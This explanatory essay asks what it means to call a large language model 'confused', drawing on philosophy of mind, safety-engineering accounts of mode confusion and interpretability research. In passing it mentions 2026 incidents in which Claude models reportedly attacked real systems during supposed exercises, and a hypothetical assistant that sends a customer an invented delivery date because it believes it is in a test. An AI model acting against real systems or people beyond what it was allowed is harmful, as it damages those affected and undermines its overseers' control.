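# Can a large language model be confused?

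## What people mean when they say a language model was confused

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to continue any text it receives by training on a very large amount of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do "agents", which let a model send email, edit files or search a database. When one of these systems mixes things up, people often say that it "got confused". The word comes from how we talk about people, and philosophers and engineers disagree about what it means even for a person to be confused.

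In an invented example, a shop runs a support assistant built on a language model. Two customers, Jaya Patel and Jonah Patel, both appear in the records as J. Patel. Jaya's lamp is still in the warehouse, but Jonah's kettle arrived this morning. When Jaya asks about her order, the assistant tells her that her parcel has arrived. The shop's manager says the assistant was confused.

She could mean only that the message was wrong. She could mean that the assistant had the wrong delivery status for Jaya's order, or that it had mistaken Jaya and Jonah for the same customer. Or she could mean that it felt puzzled, as a new clerk might when looking at two files with the same name. These are different claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

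Tests on real models produce slips much like this one. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, gave five models 60 simulated office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" when the address book held more than one. The models picked the right tool every time. But where people or things shared a name, the models acted on the wrong target in 20% of runs under the four methods that pressed them to act. Under two other methods, which let the models hold back when the target was unclear, they never acted on a wrong target, but the share of tasks completed fell from about three quarters to less than a third. The 20% figure therefore applies to models under pressure to choose, and it doesn't measure what happened inside them to produce the errors.

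### How a language model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", the token "be" should get a high probability. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result, a process called next-token prediction. The text the model can take in at one time is its context window. In the shop, the window might hold the manager's instructions, the order records the software fetched, and Jaya's question.

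The software usually picks the next word partly by chance. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a technical report by the company that makes Claude, describes software that discards very unlikely words, then draws at random from the rest according to the model's probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers even when the model hasn't changed.

A neural network computes the probabilities from the text. It is a large stack of simple calculations whose settings come from training. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and revises the list layer by layer, mixing in information from other tokens. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the philosophical debates, gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where the numbers for "it" have to take in information from "class". The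 numbers the network computes while processing a text are called its activations.

Part of this work is binding, or keeping track of which property belongs to which object. In "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", the model's activations have to link jam to Pete. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes earlier research indicating that models gather the information about each group, such as Pete and jam, at its last item, so the activations for "jam" also carry information about Pete. The shop's assistant likewise has to keep track of which parcel belongs to which of the two Patels.

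Researchers can look for such information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one fact from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes.

Many recent models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the assistant had written "J. Patel's kettle was delivered today, so I can tell the customer it has arrived", the manager would have a clue, but a fallible one. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the content and logic of a chain of thought can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct.

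People who say "it was confused" may also mean different things by "it". Training on raw text yields a base model, which continues any text plausibly, whether a recipe or a quarrel in a play. Further training turns this into an assistant that follows instructions and holds a conversation. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the first stage teaches the network to simulate many characters, and the second selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, who is something like a character in a story that the network generates. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers instead proposes that "it" is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, insists on distinguishing the bare model from the larger system that developers build around it.

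This matters because one candidate can be confused or mistaken when another isn't. To write convincing lines for a clerk in a comedy who mixes up customers, a network would probably have to tell those customers apart. The shop's system as a whole could also be wrong about a parcel because its database is wrong, even though the network reads the database correctly.

### Four senses of the word

A *behavioural error* is an output or action that is wrong by the standard of the task, whatever caused it. The manager can establish one by comparing the message with the facts about the order, without a theory of how the assistant works internally.

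A *mismatch* occurs when a system's internal model of the world is wrong about something that guides what the system does. Every internal model also omits or gets wrong many things that don't guide the system's behavior, and these don't count as mismatches. Engineers use the term *mode confusion* for a human version, in which a pilot or control-room operator is wrong about which mode an automated system is in.

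Evidence for a mismatch has to come partly from inside the model, and Millière and Buckner describe how to collect it. Their example is a model that writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers first check whether a probe reads the subject as plural from the activations. If it does, they shift the activations toward "singular" without changing anything else. If the verb is then correct, that is good though not conclusive evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject. The same method could work for Jaya's order. Researchers would check whether a probe reads "delivered" where it should read "in the warehouse" and, if it does, correct the activations and look at the new reply. Millière and Buckner add that the test presupposes some independent account of what the internal state is supposed to be about, because a state that is not about anything cannot be wrong.

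*Mistaking* is treating two things as one, or one thing as two, in thought or in internal representation. In *Confusion is corruptive belief in false identity*, Unnsteinsson (2016) calls the first combinatory confusion and the second separatory confusion. A dog shows combinatory confusion if it chases two similar rabbits, sees only one at a time, and tracks them as one rabbit. It shows separatory confusion if it holds a bone and takes the bone's reflection in a pond for another bone. An assistant that merged Jaya and Jonah would show combinatory confusion. If Jaya wrote from two email addresses and the assistant opened two customer histories for her, that would be separatory confusion.

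One wrong message is weak evidence that the assistant has mistaken one customer for the other. If it has merged the two, Jonah's street should turn up in its answers about Jaya's address, and news about either of them should change what it says about both. Someone with access to the activations could also check whether they represent the two customers separately.

Experiments on binding give some idea of how a model might conflate two things internally. *Slot Machines* (2026) tested models on sentences like "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", where the single word "food" has to carry a link to each person. Models often failed, and the smallest barely beat chance. They did substantially better on "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which reports the same facts in another order. This suggests that models have difficulty storing two links in one place, but it doesn't show that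 a model took Alice and Bob for one person.

*Felt confusion* is the experience of being puzzled, which is different from being wrong. We judge whether people feel confused by what they say about themselves and by signs like hesitation. This evidence is hard to use with a language model because it has learned from human writing, in which people often say they are confused. It could therefore produce "I'm confused" whether or not it felt anything. A model may also not feel anything at all. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current models are unlikely to be conscious.

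### How the senses come apart

Suppose the assistant's activations have everything right about Jaya and her lamp, and the network gives a 98% probability to a reply that begins correctly and 2% to one that begins "Good news, it has arrived". Over a thousand such conversations, about twenty customers would get the wrong message. The internal state would be the same in all thousand. In those twenty cases there is a behavioural error, and the cause is the draw. (A critic could answer that the 2% must come from somewhere and is itself a trace of a slight mix-up. That may be true of some models, but it needs showing.)

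Faults in the surrounding software can also make a model seem confused. In August 2025, a misconfiguration on some of Anthropic's servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, and a few people who asked a question in English may have seen a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. They might well have said that Claude was confused about which language to use. Anthropic traced the problem to its infrastructure, so an engineer would not have found the cause by looking for a wrong belief about the user's language. A separate bug sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration.

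In other cases, a model answers wrongly even though the right information is inside it. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave models a list of eight names, each with a task, followed by a block of random tokens and a question about one of the names. For the trials a model got wrong, they tested whether a probe could still find the correct task in the model's activations. Across the 14 models with enough errors to measure, the probe was right about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight listed tasks. When they kept the list fixed and asked about a different name, the probe's output tended to change to match, which suggests that it picked up the pairing of names and tasks and not just which words were present.

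They also tried pushing the activations toward the probe's reading. This raised accuracy on all eight models they tested, by about 17 percentage points on average, so at least some of the information was usable. A version of the method with fixed settings did much less for several smaller models. The networks were small by current standards, the task was artificial, and an average can't show whether the model internally represented the right answer in any single case where it gave a wrong one. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that answers wrongly also has a wrong internal picture.

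A model can also mistake one person for another without giving a wrong answer. In a variant of the example, Jaya and Jonah both ordered the same kettle, and both kettles arrived this morning. An assistant that has merged the two customers will correctly tell Jaya that her kettle has arrived, because the answer doesn't depend on how many customers there are. The mistake leads to an error when Jonah returns his kettle and the assistant offers Jaya a refund.

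Or suppose that the assistant keeps the two customers distinct, but a warehouse worker scanned the wrong label, so the record says that the lamp has arrived. The record is wrong, but the assistant hasn't mistaken one thing for another. Many people would call the assistant misinformed and hesitate to call it confused. This may be because, as Unnsteinsson remarks, the English word seems to fit only when we consider the confused party partly responsible for its state. He sets this aside as a quirk of English that a general theory should not follow, though it probably affects how people hear the word when it is applied to a commercial product.

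People are often wrong without feeling puzzled. Unnsteinsson discusses a man who has met the identical twins Bill and Biff many times, but never together. The twins have tricked him into believing that they are one person called Phil, and he has no reason to feel puzzled. People can also feel puzzled without being wrong, like a clerk who notices two J. Patels and asks for a postcode.

Software can ask a clarifying question just by comparing two scores, though an onlooker might take the question for puzzlement. Suresh Babu and Indukuri propose a rule that lets an agent act only if its best candidate scores above a set threshold and leads the runner-up by a set margin. Otherwise the agent asks, for example, whether the user means Alex Chen from the launch team or Alex Kumar from customer success.

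### Where the positions divide

People disagree about what confusion is, and stricter accounts allow fewer systems to count as confused. Unnsteinsson holds that mistaking one thing for another means having a false belief about identity, possibly an implicit one. The philosopher Joseph Camp denies that this can be right for someone who has merged two things in their mind, since that person has no separate thought of each to connect. An engineer who cares about mismatches needs neither view, only a system with some internal estimate that can differ from the facts.

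People who agree on an account of confusion can still disagree about whether a language model has the states that account requires. Millière and Buckner describe a wide range of views on belief. Some people hold that ascribing beliefs to a language model is a category error, while others treat it as a useful fiction. Others accept that models have internal representations but doubt that these are stable enough to count as beliefs, since the output can change with the wording of the prompt. Some philosophers say that models literally have beliefs, because models answer questions and answering a question requires beliefs. Chalmers speaks of "quasi-beliefs". If confusion requires belief, all these disputes apply to confusion as well.

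A separate question is whether the word is useful even where it does not fit literally. Shanahan points out that people harmlessly say "my phone thinks we're in the car park" because nobody takes it seriously enough to reason with the phone. He worries that language models are convincing enough for people to take such language seriously, and that words like "believes" then hide how the system works. The shop's manager faces a smaller version of this problem. Saying "it was confused" helps if it prompts someone to check how the assistant handles customers with the same name, but it wastes an afternoon if the cause was a server bug. The choice of word matters more in cases like those of 2026, when Claude models attacked real systems during what were supposed to be exercises, because a model that mistook a real company for part of the exercise needs a different remedy from one that registered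 the company as real and went ahead.

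## Confusion as a mismatch between a system's model and the world

A pilot who flies too low may be wrong about his altitude, or he may know it and take the risk. Accident investigators need to find out which, because a better altimeter helps only a pilot who was wrong. Safety engineers have a precise description of this kind of error, which they apply to software as well as people.

### The control loop

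Engineers describe control as a loop. A controller, which can be a person or a program, acts on a process, such as a boiler. A sensor measures the boiler's pressure, and the controller uses the reading to update its estimate of the boiler's state. If the controller estimates that the pressure is too high, it opens a valve, the pressure falls, and the sensor detects the change. The estimate and the controller's assumptions about how the boiler behaves together form its process model. When the controller is a person, engineers usually call this a mental model. In a program, it may be just a few stored values.

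In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues that accidents most often happen because a controller's process model does not match the actual process, especially when every component works as designed but the components interact badly. In one real case, software that had no record that a plane was on the ground raised its landing gear. In another, the computer's model still represented the plane as airborne after it landed, and the computer overrode the pilots when they tried to brake. These cases show that such accidents happen, but not what share of all accidents they make up. An investigator who looks for a controller with a wrong model will also tend to find one.

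Leveson describes several ways a controller's model can fail to match the process it controls. The designers may have built in a wrong model. Feedback may be missing or false, or the controller may receive true feedback and update its model wrongly. The model may also lag behind changes in the process. On the Ariane 501 rocket, one unit sent an error message, and the software that controlled the rocket's orientation processed the message as a measurement. The onboard computer then sent an unsafe command to the engine nozzles.

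A control loop can also fail when the process model is accurate. The controller may have a bad rule for choosing actions, or it may send the right command to a stuck valve.

This gives a definition of mismatch that fits on one line. Call the true state of the process s, the controller's estimate ŝ, and its rule for choosing actions π. There is a mismatch when

π(ŝ) ≠ π(s)

In words, the controller acts differently than it would have under the same rule with an accurate estimate. When Jaya asks about her lamp, s is "in the warehouse" and ŝ is "delivered", and the assistant would reply differently in each case. If the assistant's only error were the lamp's warehouse shelf, Jaya would get the same answer, so the error wouldn't count. Acting badly on an accurate estimate doesn't count either, because the fault is then in π.

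The comparison has to cover later actions as well, because a false estimate can be harmless until an action depends on it. A controller can also be right about the present state but wrong about how its next action will change that state.

### Mode confusion

Most of the research on people concerns modes. An autopilot can climb at a fixed rate or at a fixed airspeed, for example, and the same control may have different effects in different modes. Sarter and Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, draw on studies of airline pilots in highly automated cockpits. They argue that flexible automation gives its supervisor extra work. The pilot has to know what each mode does, choose the right one and keep track of which one is active. When designers add modes without helping pilots with these tasks, new kinds of error appear.

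*Engineering a Safer World* describes a fatal mismatch of this sort in an Airbus A320 accident in Bangalore. During the approach, the pilot switched off his flight director, a cockpit guidance system, and assumed that the copilot would do the same. With both off, the automatic throttle would have controlled the airspeed. But the copilot's was still on, so when the crew selected a lower altitude, the aircraft entered a different mode, called open descent, which contributed to a crash short of the runway.

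In cases like this, engineers call the crew confused, but not the automation. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, writes that operators now often do the wrong thing because they are "confused about the current state of the system". Yet when she defines the control loop, she attributes "beliefs", held in process models, to both human and automated controllers. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, training slides on a related hazard analysis method, also explains "process model" as "beliefs".

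When a pilot believes the autopilot is in one mode and it is in another, only the pilot is confused, because only the pilot has a model of the other. The autopilot's mode is just the state it is in, not an estimate of what the pilot believes, so it can't be wrong about the pilot. Who was at fault is a separate question. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, treats mode error as a breakdown that requires both a user who loses track of the mode and a device that responds differently to the same input in different modes.

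### Searching for the disagreement

If mode confusion is a disagreement between two models, a computer can look for it before anyone flies the plane. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) describes both the autopilot and a pilot's likely mental model of it as state machines, which list the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. He then runs the two together and has a program search every state they can reach for one in which they disagree, a method called model checking.

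His example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One crew had to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain entered 5,000 feet, which armed altitude capture, a function that keeps the aircraft from climbing past the chosen altitude. He then selected a climb rate of about 2,000 feet a minute and, as they passed 4,000 feet, set the autopilot to hold a fixed airspeed instead.

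Three seconds later the autopilot switched into a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly. This also disarmed altitude capture, because the levelling mode had replaced it. A tenth of a second later, the captain increased the climb rate to about 4,000 feet a minute. This returned the autopilot to an ordinary climb, with nothing armed to stop it. As the aircraft went through 5,000 feet the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet with a warning sounding.

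Even his explanation was wrong, because capture had armed and the autopilot had then disarmed it. The only sign of the danger was a small display window that went blank a tenth of a second before he changed the climb rate.

Rushby models the autopilot with only a pitch mode (vertical speed, airspeed, levelling or hold) and a yes-or-no value for whether capture is armed, leaving out the actual speeds and altitudes. The pilot's mental model has a single yes-or-no value, for whether capture is in force. The capture button switches this value on and off, and reaching the chosen altitude switches it off. The pilot's model doesn't include the levelling mode. That isn't necessarily a defect, since a good mental model leaves out what the operator doesn't need.

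The aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude if capture is armed or if the levelling mode is active. So Rushby requires that the two models always satisfy

pilot's "capture in force" = (capture armed OR levelling mode active)

The program tried the possible events in different orders. In about a quarter of a second, it found three events that broke the rule, the same three that had surprised the captain.

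| Event | Autopilot's pitch mode | Capture armed? | Pilot's model: capture in force? | Rule satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

As the aircraft nears the altitude, the pilot still correctly expects it to stop climbing there. He mispredicts what happens next because his model doesn't include the rule that selecting a climb rate cancels the capture.

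Repairing the design took several attempts. Leveson and a colleague had earlier proposed that capture should stay armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude and holds it. Rushby put this into his description of the autopilot, and the program found a new disagreement: a pilot who pressed the hold button on the way up would disarm capture without expecting to. Rushby changed the hold button so that it only suspended capture. The program then found that if a pilot pressed the capture button again to cancel capture after the levelling mode had begun, the aircraft would level off anyway. Once Rushby made the autopilot ignore the capture button during levelling, the program found no more disagreements.

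That final search covered only seven states, though Rushby notes that engineers in other fields routinely use such programs to search tens of millions of states. He doesn't claim that his version matches the real MD-88 autopilot, or that any particular pilot thinks this way. The method finds designs that a reasonable operator could misread. It also gives the engineering account a test that a machine can run and that can come out negative, which the other accounts of confusion often lack.

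### A case with no one at the controls

The MD-88 had a captain who could be called confused, but its own software was controlling NASA's Mars Polar Lander when it descended to Mars on 3 December 1999. The lander's antenna pointed away from Earth during the descent, and nobody heard from it again. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), written by a review board at the laboratory that managed the mission, concludes that the software probably shut the engines down too early.

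The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor that detected ground contact, and the software read each sensor 100 times a second. If two readings in a row from one leg showed contact, the software stored "touched down" for that leg.

The trouble probably began about 1,500 metres up, when the legs unfolded while the lander hung from its parachute. In tests, the jolt of unfolding usually set off the sensors, typically for 5 to 33 milliseconds. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always give two contact readings in a row, which changed the stored value to "touched down", and nothing in the program changed it back.

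About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software began to act on the stored values. It first checked for stuck sensors by looking at their latest readings. The jolt was over by then, so the sensors correctly read "no contact" and passed the check. But the stored value was still "touched down", so the software cut the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

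The lander sent no data during the descent, so the board couldn't confirm any of this. It listed six other plausible causes, including a damaged heat shield and a landing site too rough to survive. Still, JPL called the evidence for an early shutdown compelling. Engineers had unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice in a chamber at Martian temperatures, and both times at least one leg gave a signal long enough to stop the engines.

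If the board is right, this mismatch involved no operator. The stored estimate was "on the ground" when the lander was still 40 metres up. The rule "stop the engines on touchdown" was a good one, and would have kept the engines running if the estimate had been accurate. Lecture notes on Leveson's theory from MIT OpenCourseWare list this type of failure, in which a command that could be safe comes at the wrong time. For a later lander, engineers fixed the problem with a line of code that reset the stored value.

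If anything was wrong about whether the lander had touched down, it was the stored value rather than the designers. They didn't know about the jolt, and the engineers who wrote the software's specification left out a requirement not to use the sensor data until the lander was near the ground, but no designer believed that the lander was on the ground when it was 40 metres up. A sceptic could reply that the value only meant "touchdown or a jolt", and so was true (philosophers call this the disjunction problem), but an engineer would point out that the value's job in the program was to mark touchdown.

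### Does the account let in too much?

By this definition, people and machines are confused all the time. A driver with a year-old map misses the new bypass, and a clerk with a slow watch closes the shop late, but we wouldn't normally call either of them confused.

Many false estimates have no effect. Rushby shows this by adding a forgetful pilot to his example, whose belief about whether capture is armed can flip at any moment for no reason. He also adds a light that shows whether capture is armed, and has the pilot check it before every action. The two models still differ at times, but they match whenever she has just acted, which is when she needs to predict what the aircraft will do. Rushby therefore treats the remaining differences as unimportant.

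The old map is still a problem, though, because it did change the driver's route. The shop's mis-scanned label is too, because it led the assistant to give Jaya a wrong answer it could not have avoided. An engineer could tighten the account by counting a mismatch as confusion only if the system already had information that should have corrected it. That would include the lander, whose sensors were reading "no contact" at 40 metres, but not the assistant with the mis-scanned record.

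This narrower notion is closer to how people use the word, but it separates cases that are the same problem for someone trying to prevent wrong replies. Suppose two assistants rely on the same false record and send the same wrong reply, and one of them also has an email from the warehouse that it failed to take into account. Only that one would be confused, though the record needs correcting in both cases. It seems better to keep the broad notion, call it a mismatch, and accept that people won't call every mismatch confusion.

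Thermostats are a harder case. A thermostat in direct sunlight will leave the heating off in a cold room. Its sensor gives it something like an estimate of the room's temperature, and it acts wrongly because that estimate is too high. If this counts as confusion, then even very simple systems can be confused.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued that we may ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a similar view. McCarthy was willing to ascribe only three possible beliefs to a thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He did not give it beliefs about its own beliefs.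 He conceded that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, but he thought the simple case made clear what such an ascription involves. He thought ascriptions were most useful for machines whose structure we only partly know.

One day, for example, it was unbearably hot upstairs in his house. The upstairs thermostat might have wrongly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace's thermostat might have wrongly believed that the water was too cold. It turned out that neither had, and that a controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. Talk of belief helps here because it separates the possible faults, so the plumber knows to check a sensor if there is a false belief and a valve if an attempt failed. Leveson makes the same distinction between a wrong process model and a right command that has no effect.

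McCarthy's argument makes it defensible to say that the thermostat has a false belief, but it doesn't follow that we should call it confused. We could count a system as confused only if it stores an estimate, which would exclude simple thermostats but not the lander. A simple thermostat's estimate is just its current reading, so shading the sensor removes the error. The lander kept an estimate after the reading had changed, so it could be wrong while all its sensors were right.

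But under this definition, the lander's software could be confused, even though its estimate of whether it had landed consisted of three yes-or-no values. People who find that absurd must think confusion requires more than a mismatch, perhaps thoughts about particular things or an experience of being lost. An engineer could agree not to call the software confused and still need to know whether its estimate was false.

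### What a language model's process model would be

Leveson locates a program's process model in the values it uses to decide what to do. A language model has no line of code labelled "lamp delivered", so the best candidates are activations that carry information about Jaya's order and affect the reply.

The shop's system as a whole has a larger process model, which includes the order record in the context window and any notes the assistant saves for later. The network's settings also hold assumptions from training, such as who runs a company, and these may already be out of date when the shop first switches the assistant on.

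Researchers could adapt Rushby's method to an agent that moves files. They would record where each file really is, use a probe to read the network's estimate after every step, and look for the first step at which the two differ. They couldn't search every case, because there are far too many possible texts. There may also be no single ŝ to compare with the facts if the network's answers change with the wording of the question. Rushby avoids this problem by writing the pilot's model himself.

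Agents also operate tools that have modes. A payment service might have a test mode, in which no money moves, and a live mode, in which it does. An agent that issues practice refunds in live mode because it thinks the service is in test mode is in the same position as the MD-88 captain. Mode confusion is the natural term for its state, and the Claude incidents of 2026 raise the question of whether something like this can happen with real companies.

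This kind of mismatch can come entirely from the text people give the model. Developers usually begin the context window with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions and background facts. Suppose the shop's system prompt gives customers 30 days to return goods. The manager cuts this to 14 days but forgets to update the prompt. Twenty days after her lamp arrives, Jaya asks whether she can still return it, and the assistant says yes. Its estimate of the return period is false, which makes its answer wrong, but the network has read the prompt correctly and the reply follows from it.

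A system prompt can also be false from the start. If the manager connects the assistant to the shop's real email account but writes in the prompt that this is a test and no message will reach a customer, the assistant may send Jaya an invented delivery date. An outdated document can have the same effect, for example when the software fetches last year's price list and the assistant quotes from it.

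People are no better protected against bad input. NASA lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, a few months before the Polar Lander. *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* states that the contractor supplied navigation data in English units when the specification called for metric ones. The orbiter entered the atmosphere instead of going into orbit. The navigators could have done every calculation correctly and still got the spacecraft's position wrong. *Engineering a Safer World* states the general principle that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". A more capable language model might notice a clue that the returns policy is out of date, such as a newer date on another document. If the context window contains no clue, the model has no basis for doubting the policy.

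The network can be at fault when the right information is in the window. If the window also contains the manager's June email announcing the 14-day limit, and the assistant still offers Jaya 30 days, it may have failed to update its estimate. The error could also come from a time lag, if a courier delivered the parcel after the software fetched the record but before the assistant replied. The shop could fix that by fetching the record again just before each reply.

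The manager can test some of these explanations by correcting the system prompt and rerunning the conversation several times, since the replies depend partly on chance. If the answers are right, the old prompt was probably the problem. If they are still wrong, the network may represent the policy incorrectly, or it may represent it correctly and offer Jaya 30 days anyway, perhaps because training made it too likely to give customers what they want. The manager could distinguish between these two possibilities only with evidence from the network's activations.

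## Confusion as mistaking one thing for another

An engineer finds a mismatch by comparing a system's estimate with the facts, so she has to know what the estimate is about. Jonah's kettle has been delivered, but Jaya's lamp hasn't. If the assistant has merged the two customers and its estimate is "delivered", it may be unclear which customer the estimate is about, and so which facts to check it against. Philosophers who have studied this problem in people disagree about whether someone who has mistaken two things for one has a false belief at all.

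### Fred and his ants

Camp, in *Confusion* (2002), discusses a man called Fred whose ant colony contains two big ants. Fred mistakes them for a single ant, which he calls Charley. Suppose Ant A is by the food, Ant B is in a tunnel, and Fred tells a friend that Charley is by the food. He would be right if he meant Ant A and wrong if he meant Ant B. But he can't mean one and not the other, because he has no way to think about them separately.

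According to Camp, philosophers who discuss confusion usually assume it is a kind of ambiguity. The word "bank" is ambiguous, and someone who reasons from a fact about river banks to a conclusion about money has made a logical mistake. If "Charley" were ambiguous, Fred would make such mistakes all the time. He might see Ant A eat a crumb and Ant B carry a leaf, and conclude that some ant has done both. Camp finds nothing wrong with Fred's logic, since anyone would reason this way about an ant they had seen twice.

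Camp also denies that Fred's confusion is a false belief. In his view, when we say that Fred thinks Ant A is Ant B, we are asking others to judge Fred's reasoning by a charitable standard, not describing anything in his mind. By that standard, an argument about Charley is valid if it would be valid for someone who wasn't confused. MacFarlane's *The Logic of Confusion*, a discussion of Camp's book, compares this to giving someone a disabled parking permit rather than describing the disability.

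Camp concludes that nothing Fred says about Charley is true or false, not even "Charley is an ant", although both candidates are ants. In MacFarlane's reconstruction, the argument depends on the charitable standard. If we assign truth values to Fred's statements in any of the usual ways, some of his arguments turn out invalid or weak. For example, if he has watched Charley eat a hundred times, perhaps only fifty of those observations were of Ant A, so his evidence about each ant is weaker than he thinks. Under the charitable standard we can't judge his arguments that way, so Camp gives up the truth values.

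In a review quoted on the publisher's page for Camp's book, Leslie Armour describes a driver at Dodger Stadium who tries to unlock what she takes to be her car and thinks, "I owe $500 on this car." Then she sees a stuffed panda on the back seat and realises that the car isn't hers. On Camp's view, her thought about the debt referred to neither the car in front of her nor the one she owns.

### A logic with two advisers

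An argument is normally valid if true premises guarantee a true conclusion. This test is awkward to apply to Fred, whose premises are never true. Camp replaces truth with the opinions of two imaginary authorities, Sam, who takes "Charley" to mean Ant A, and Sal, who takes it to mean Ant B. They investigate thoroughly and then answer yes or no to simple sentences, or give no answer.

A sentence gets the value Y if at least one authority says yes and neither says no, and N if at least one says no and neither says yes. It gets Y&N if they disagree, and a question mark if neither answers. With Ant A by the food and Ant B in the tunnel, the values could be:

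| Fred's sentence | Sam, on Ant A | Sal, on Ant B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charley has six legs | Yes | Yes | Y |
| Charley is a beetle | No | No | N |
| Charley is by the food | Yes | No | Y&N |
| Charley is in the tunnel | No | Yes | Y&N |
| Charley hatched on a Tuesday | No answer | No answer | ? |

For Camp, a valid argument meets two conditions. If every premise has a yes from someone, the conclusion must have one too, and if no premise has a no, the conclusion can't have one either.

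Sam and Sal answer only simple sentences. For longer ones, Camp uses rules from the logician Nuel Belnap:

- "Not" swaps yes and no.
- An "and" sentence has a yes if both halves have one, and a no if either half has one.
- An "or" sentence has a yes if either half has one, and a no if both halves have one.

Suppose Fred argues that Charley has six legs and that Charley is by the food, so Charley has six legs and is by the food. The first premise has the value Y and the second has Y&N. The conclusion has a yes because both of its halves do, and a no because its second half does, so its value is Y&N. The argument is valid because the conclusion keeps the yes that both premises have, and its no was already in the second premise.

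Camp wants a standard that Fred would have reason to care about. Fred should want to keep whatever good advice the authorities give him, even if he would be surprised to learn that they were looking at different ants. He would also care about ordinary validity, but Camp thinks this is only because he doesn't know he is confused. The standard should also suit people who conflate two things on purpose, as Camp thinks John Locke did with mental acts and their objects.

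### MacFarlane's objections

MacFarlane is colour-blind, and his socks often don't match. People who know about his eyesight excuse him, but they don't say the socks match. He asks why we shouldn't treat Fred the same way, by admitting that his arguments are bad without blaming him for them. "Inference" can mean either something a person does or the argument she uses, and we can be charitable to the person without being charitable to the argument. A flat-earther can argue validly from absurd premises, and a sensible person can rely on a form of argument that she has every reason to trust but that fails in a few obscure cases.

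Camp thinks excusing Fred this way would be like calling someone rational because he is too stupid to notice fallacies. He imagines a person who combines, in an argument, a sentence about flushes from a poker manual with one from a home medical guide. We would think this person a poor reasoner, however innocent the mistake. MacFarlane replies that this person is not only arguing invalidly but also using the word "flush" without knowing what it means, and Fred isn't doing anything like that.

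MacFarlane also argues that confusion is a mental state. He agrees with Camp that it doesn't consist in believing falsehoods. But neither does dyslexia, and calling someone dyslexic still describes how her mind works.

He is nevertheless inclined to agree that Fred's statements about Charley have no truth value and that Fred's arguments are valid. His reason is psychological. Fred takes every use of "Charley" to be the same name, as if he had one file folder that received information from two ants. To equivocate, he would need two folders and would have to habitually put papers in the wrong one. Other philosophers call such a store a mental file. If this diagnosis is right, we could find out whether Fred is confused by studying how he stores what he learns, whereas on Camp's view there would be nothing of that sort to find.

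The logic has problems too. Sam would reject "Charley is by the food and Charley is in the tunnel" because Ant A isn't in the tunnel, and Sal would reject it because Ant B isn't by the food. But Sam accepts the first half and Sal accepts the second, so under Belnap's rules the whole sentence has the value Y&N. Camp accepts this as an anomaly. MacFarlane thinks it is a serious problem, because Fred was supposed to care about the values as records of expert advice, and here the value includes a yes that neither expert would give.

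One repair is to record who said what, so that "yes from Sam, no from Sal" differs from "no from Sam, yes from Sal". Camp rejects this because the values would then carry information that distinguishes the two ants. MacFarlane sees no good reason for this objection, though he admits that the repaired system would be ugly, especially with more than two authorities.

Camp's logic also rejects a form of argument that ordinary logic accepts, called disjunctive syllogism. For example:

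1. Charley is by the food, or Charley is a beetle.
2. Charley is not by the food.
3. So Charley is a beetle.

Sam accepts the first premise and rejects the second, and Sal does the reverse. Both premises have the value Y&N, but the conclusion has the value N. The argument is invalid because the yes in the premises is missing from the conclusion. But Camp promised to count Fred's arguments as valid whenever an unconfused person's would be.

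MacFarlane suggests speaking instead of truth at a perspective. From one perspective Fred is referring to Ant A, and from the other to Ant B. An argument is valid if it preserves truth at every perspective. The sentence that puts Charley in two places is now false at both perspectives, as it should be. Disjunctive syllogism is valid again, because its premises are never both true at the same perspective.

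This restores ordinary logic, but it does little to protect Fred from error. He could get one premise from watching Ant A and another from watching Ant B, reason validly, and reach a conclusion that is false at both perspectives. MacFarlane offers the idea tentatively and leaves open what "true at a perspective" means, and so whether Fred has any reason to care about it.

### Losing track of things

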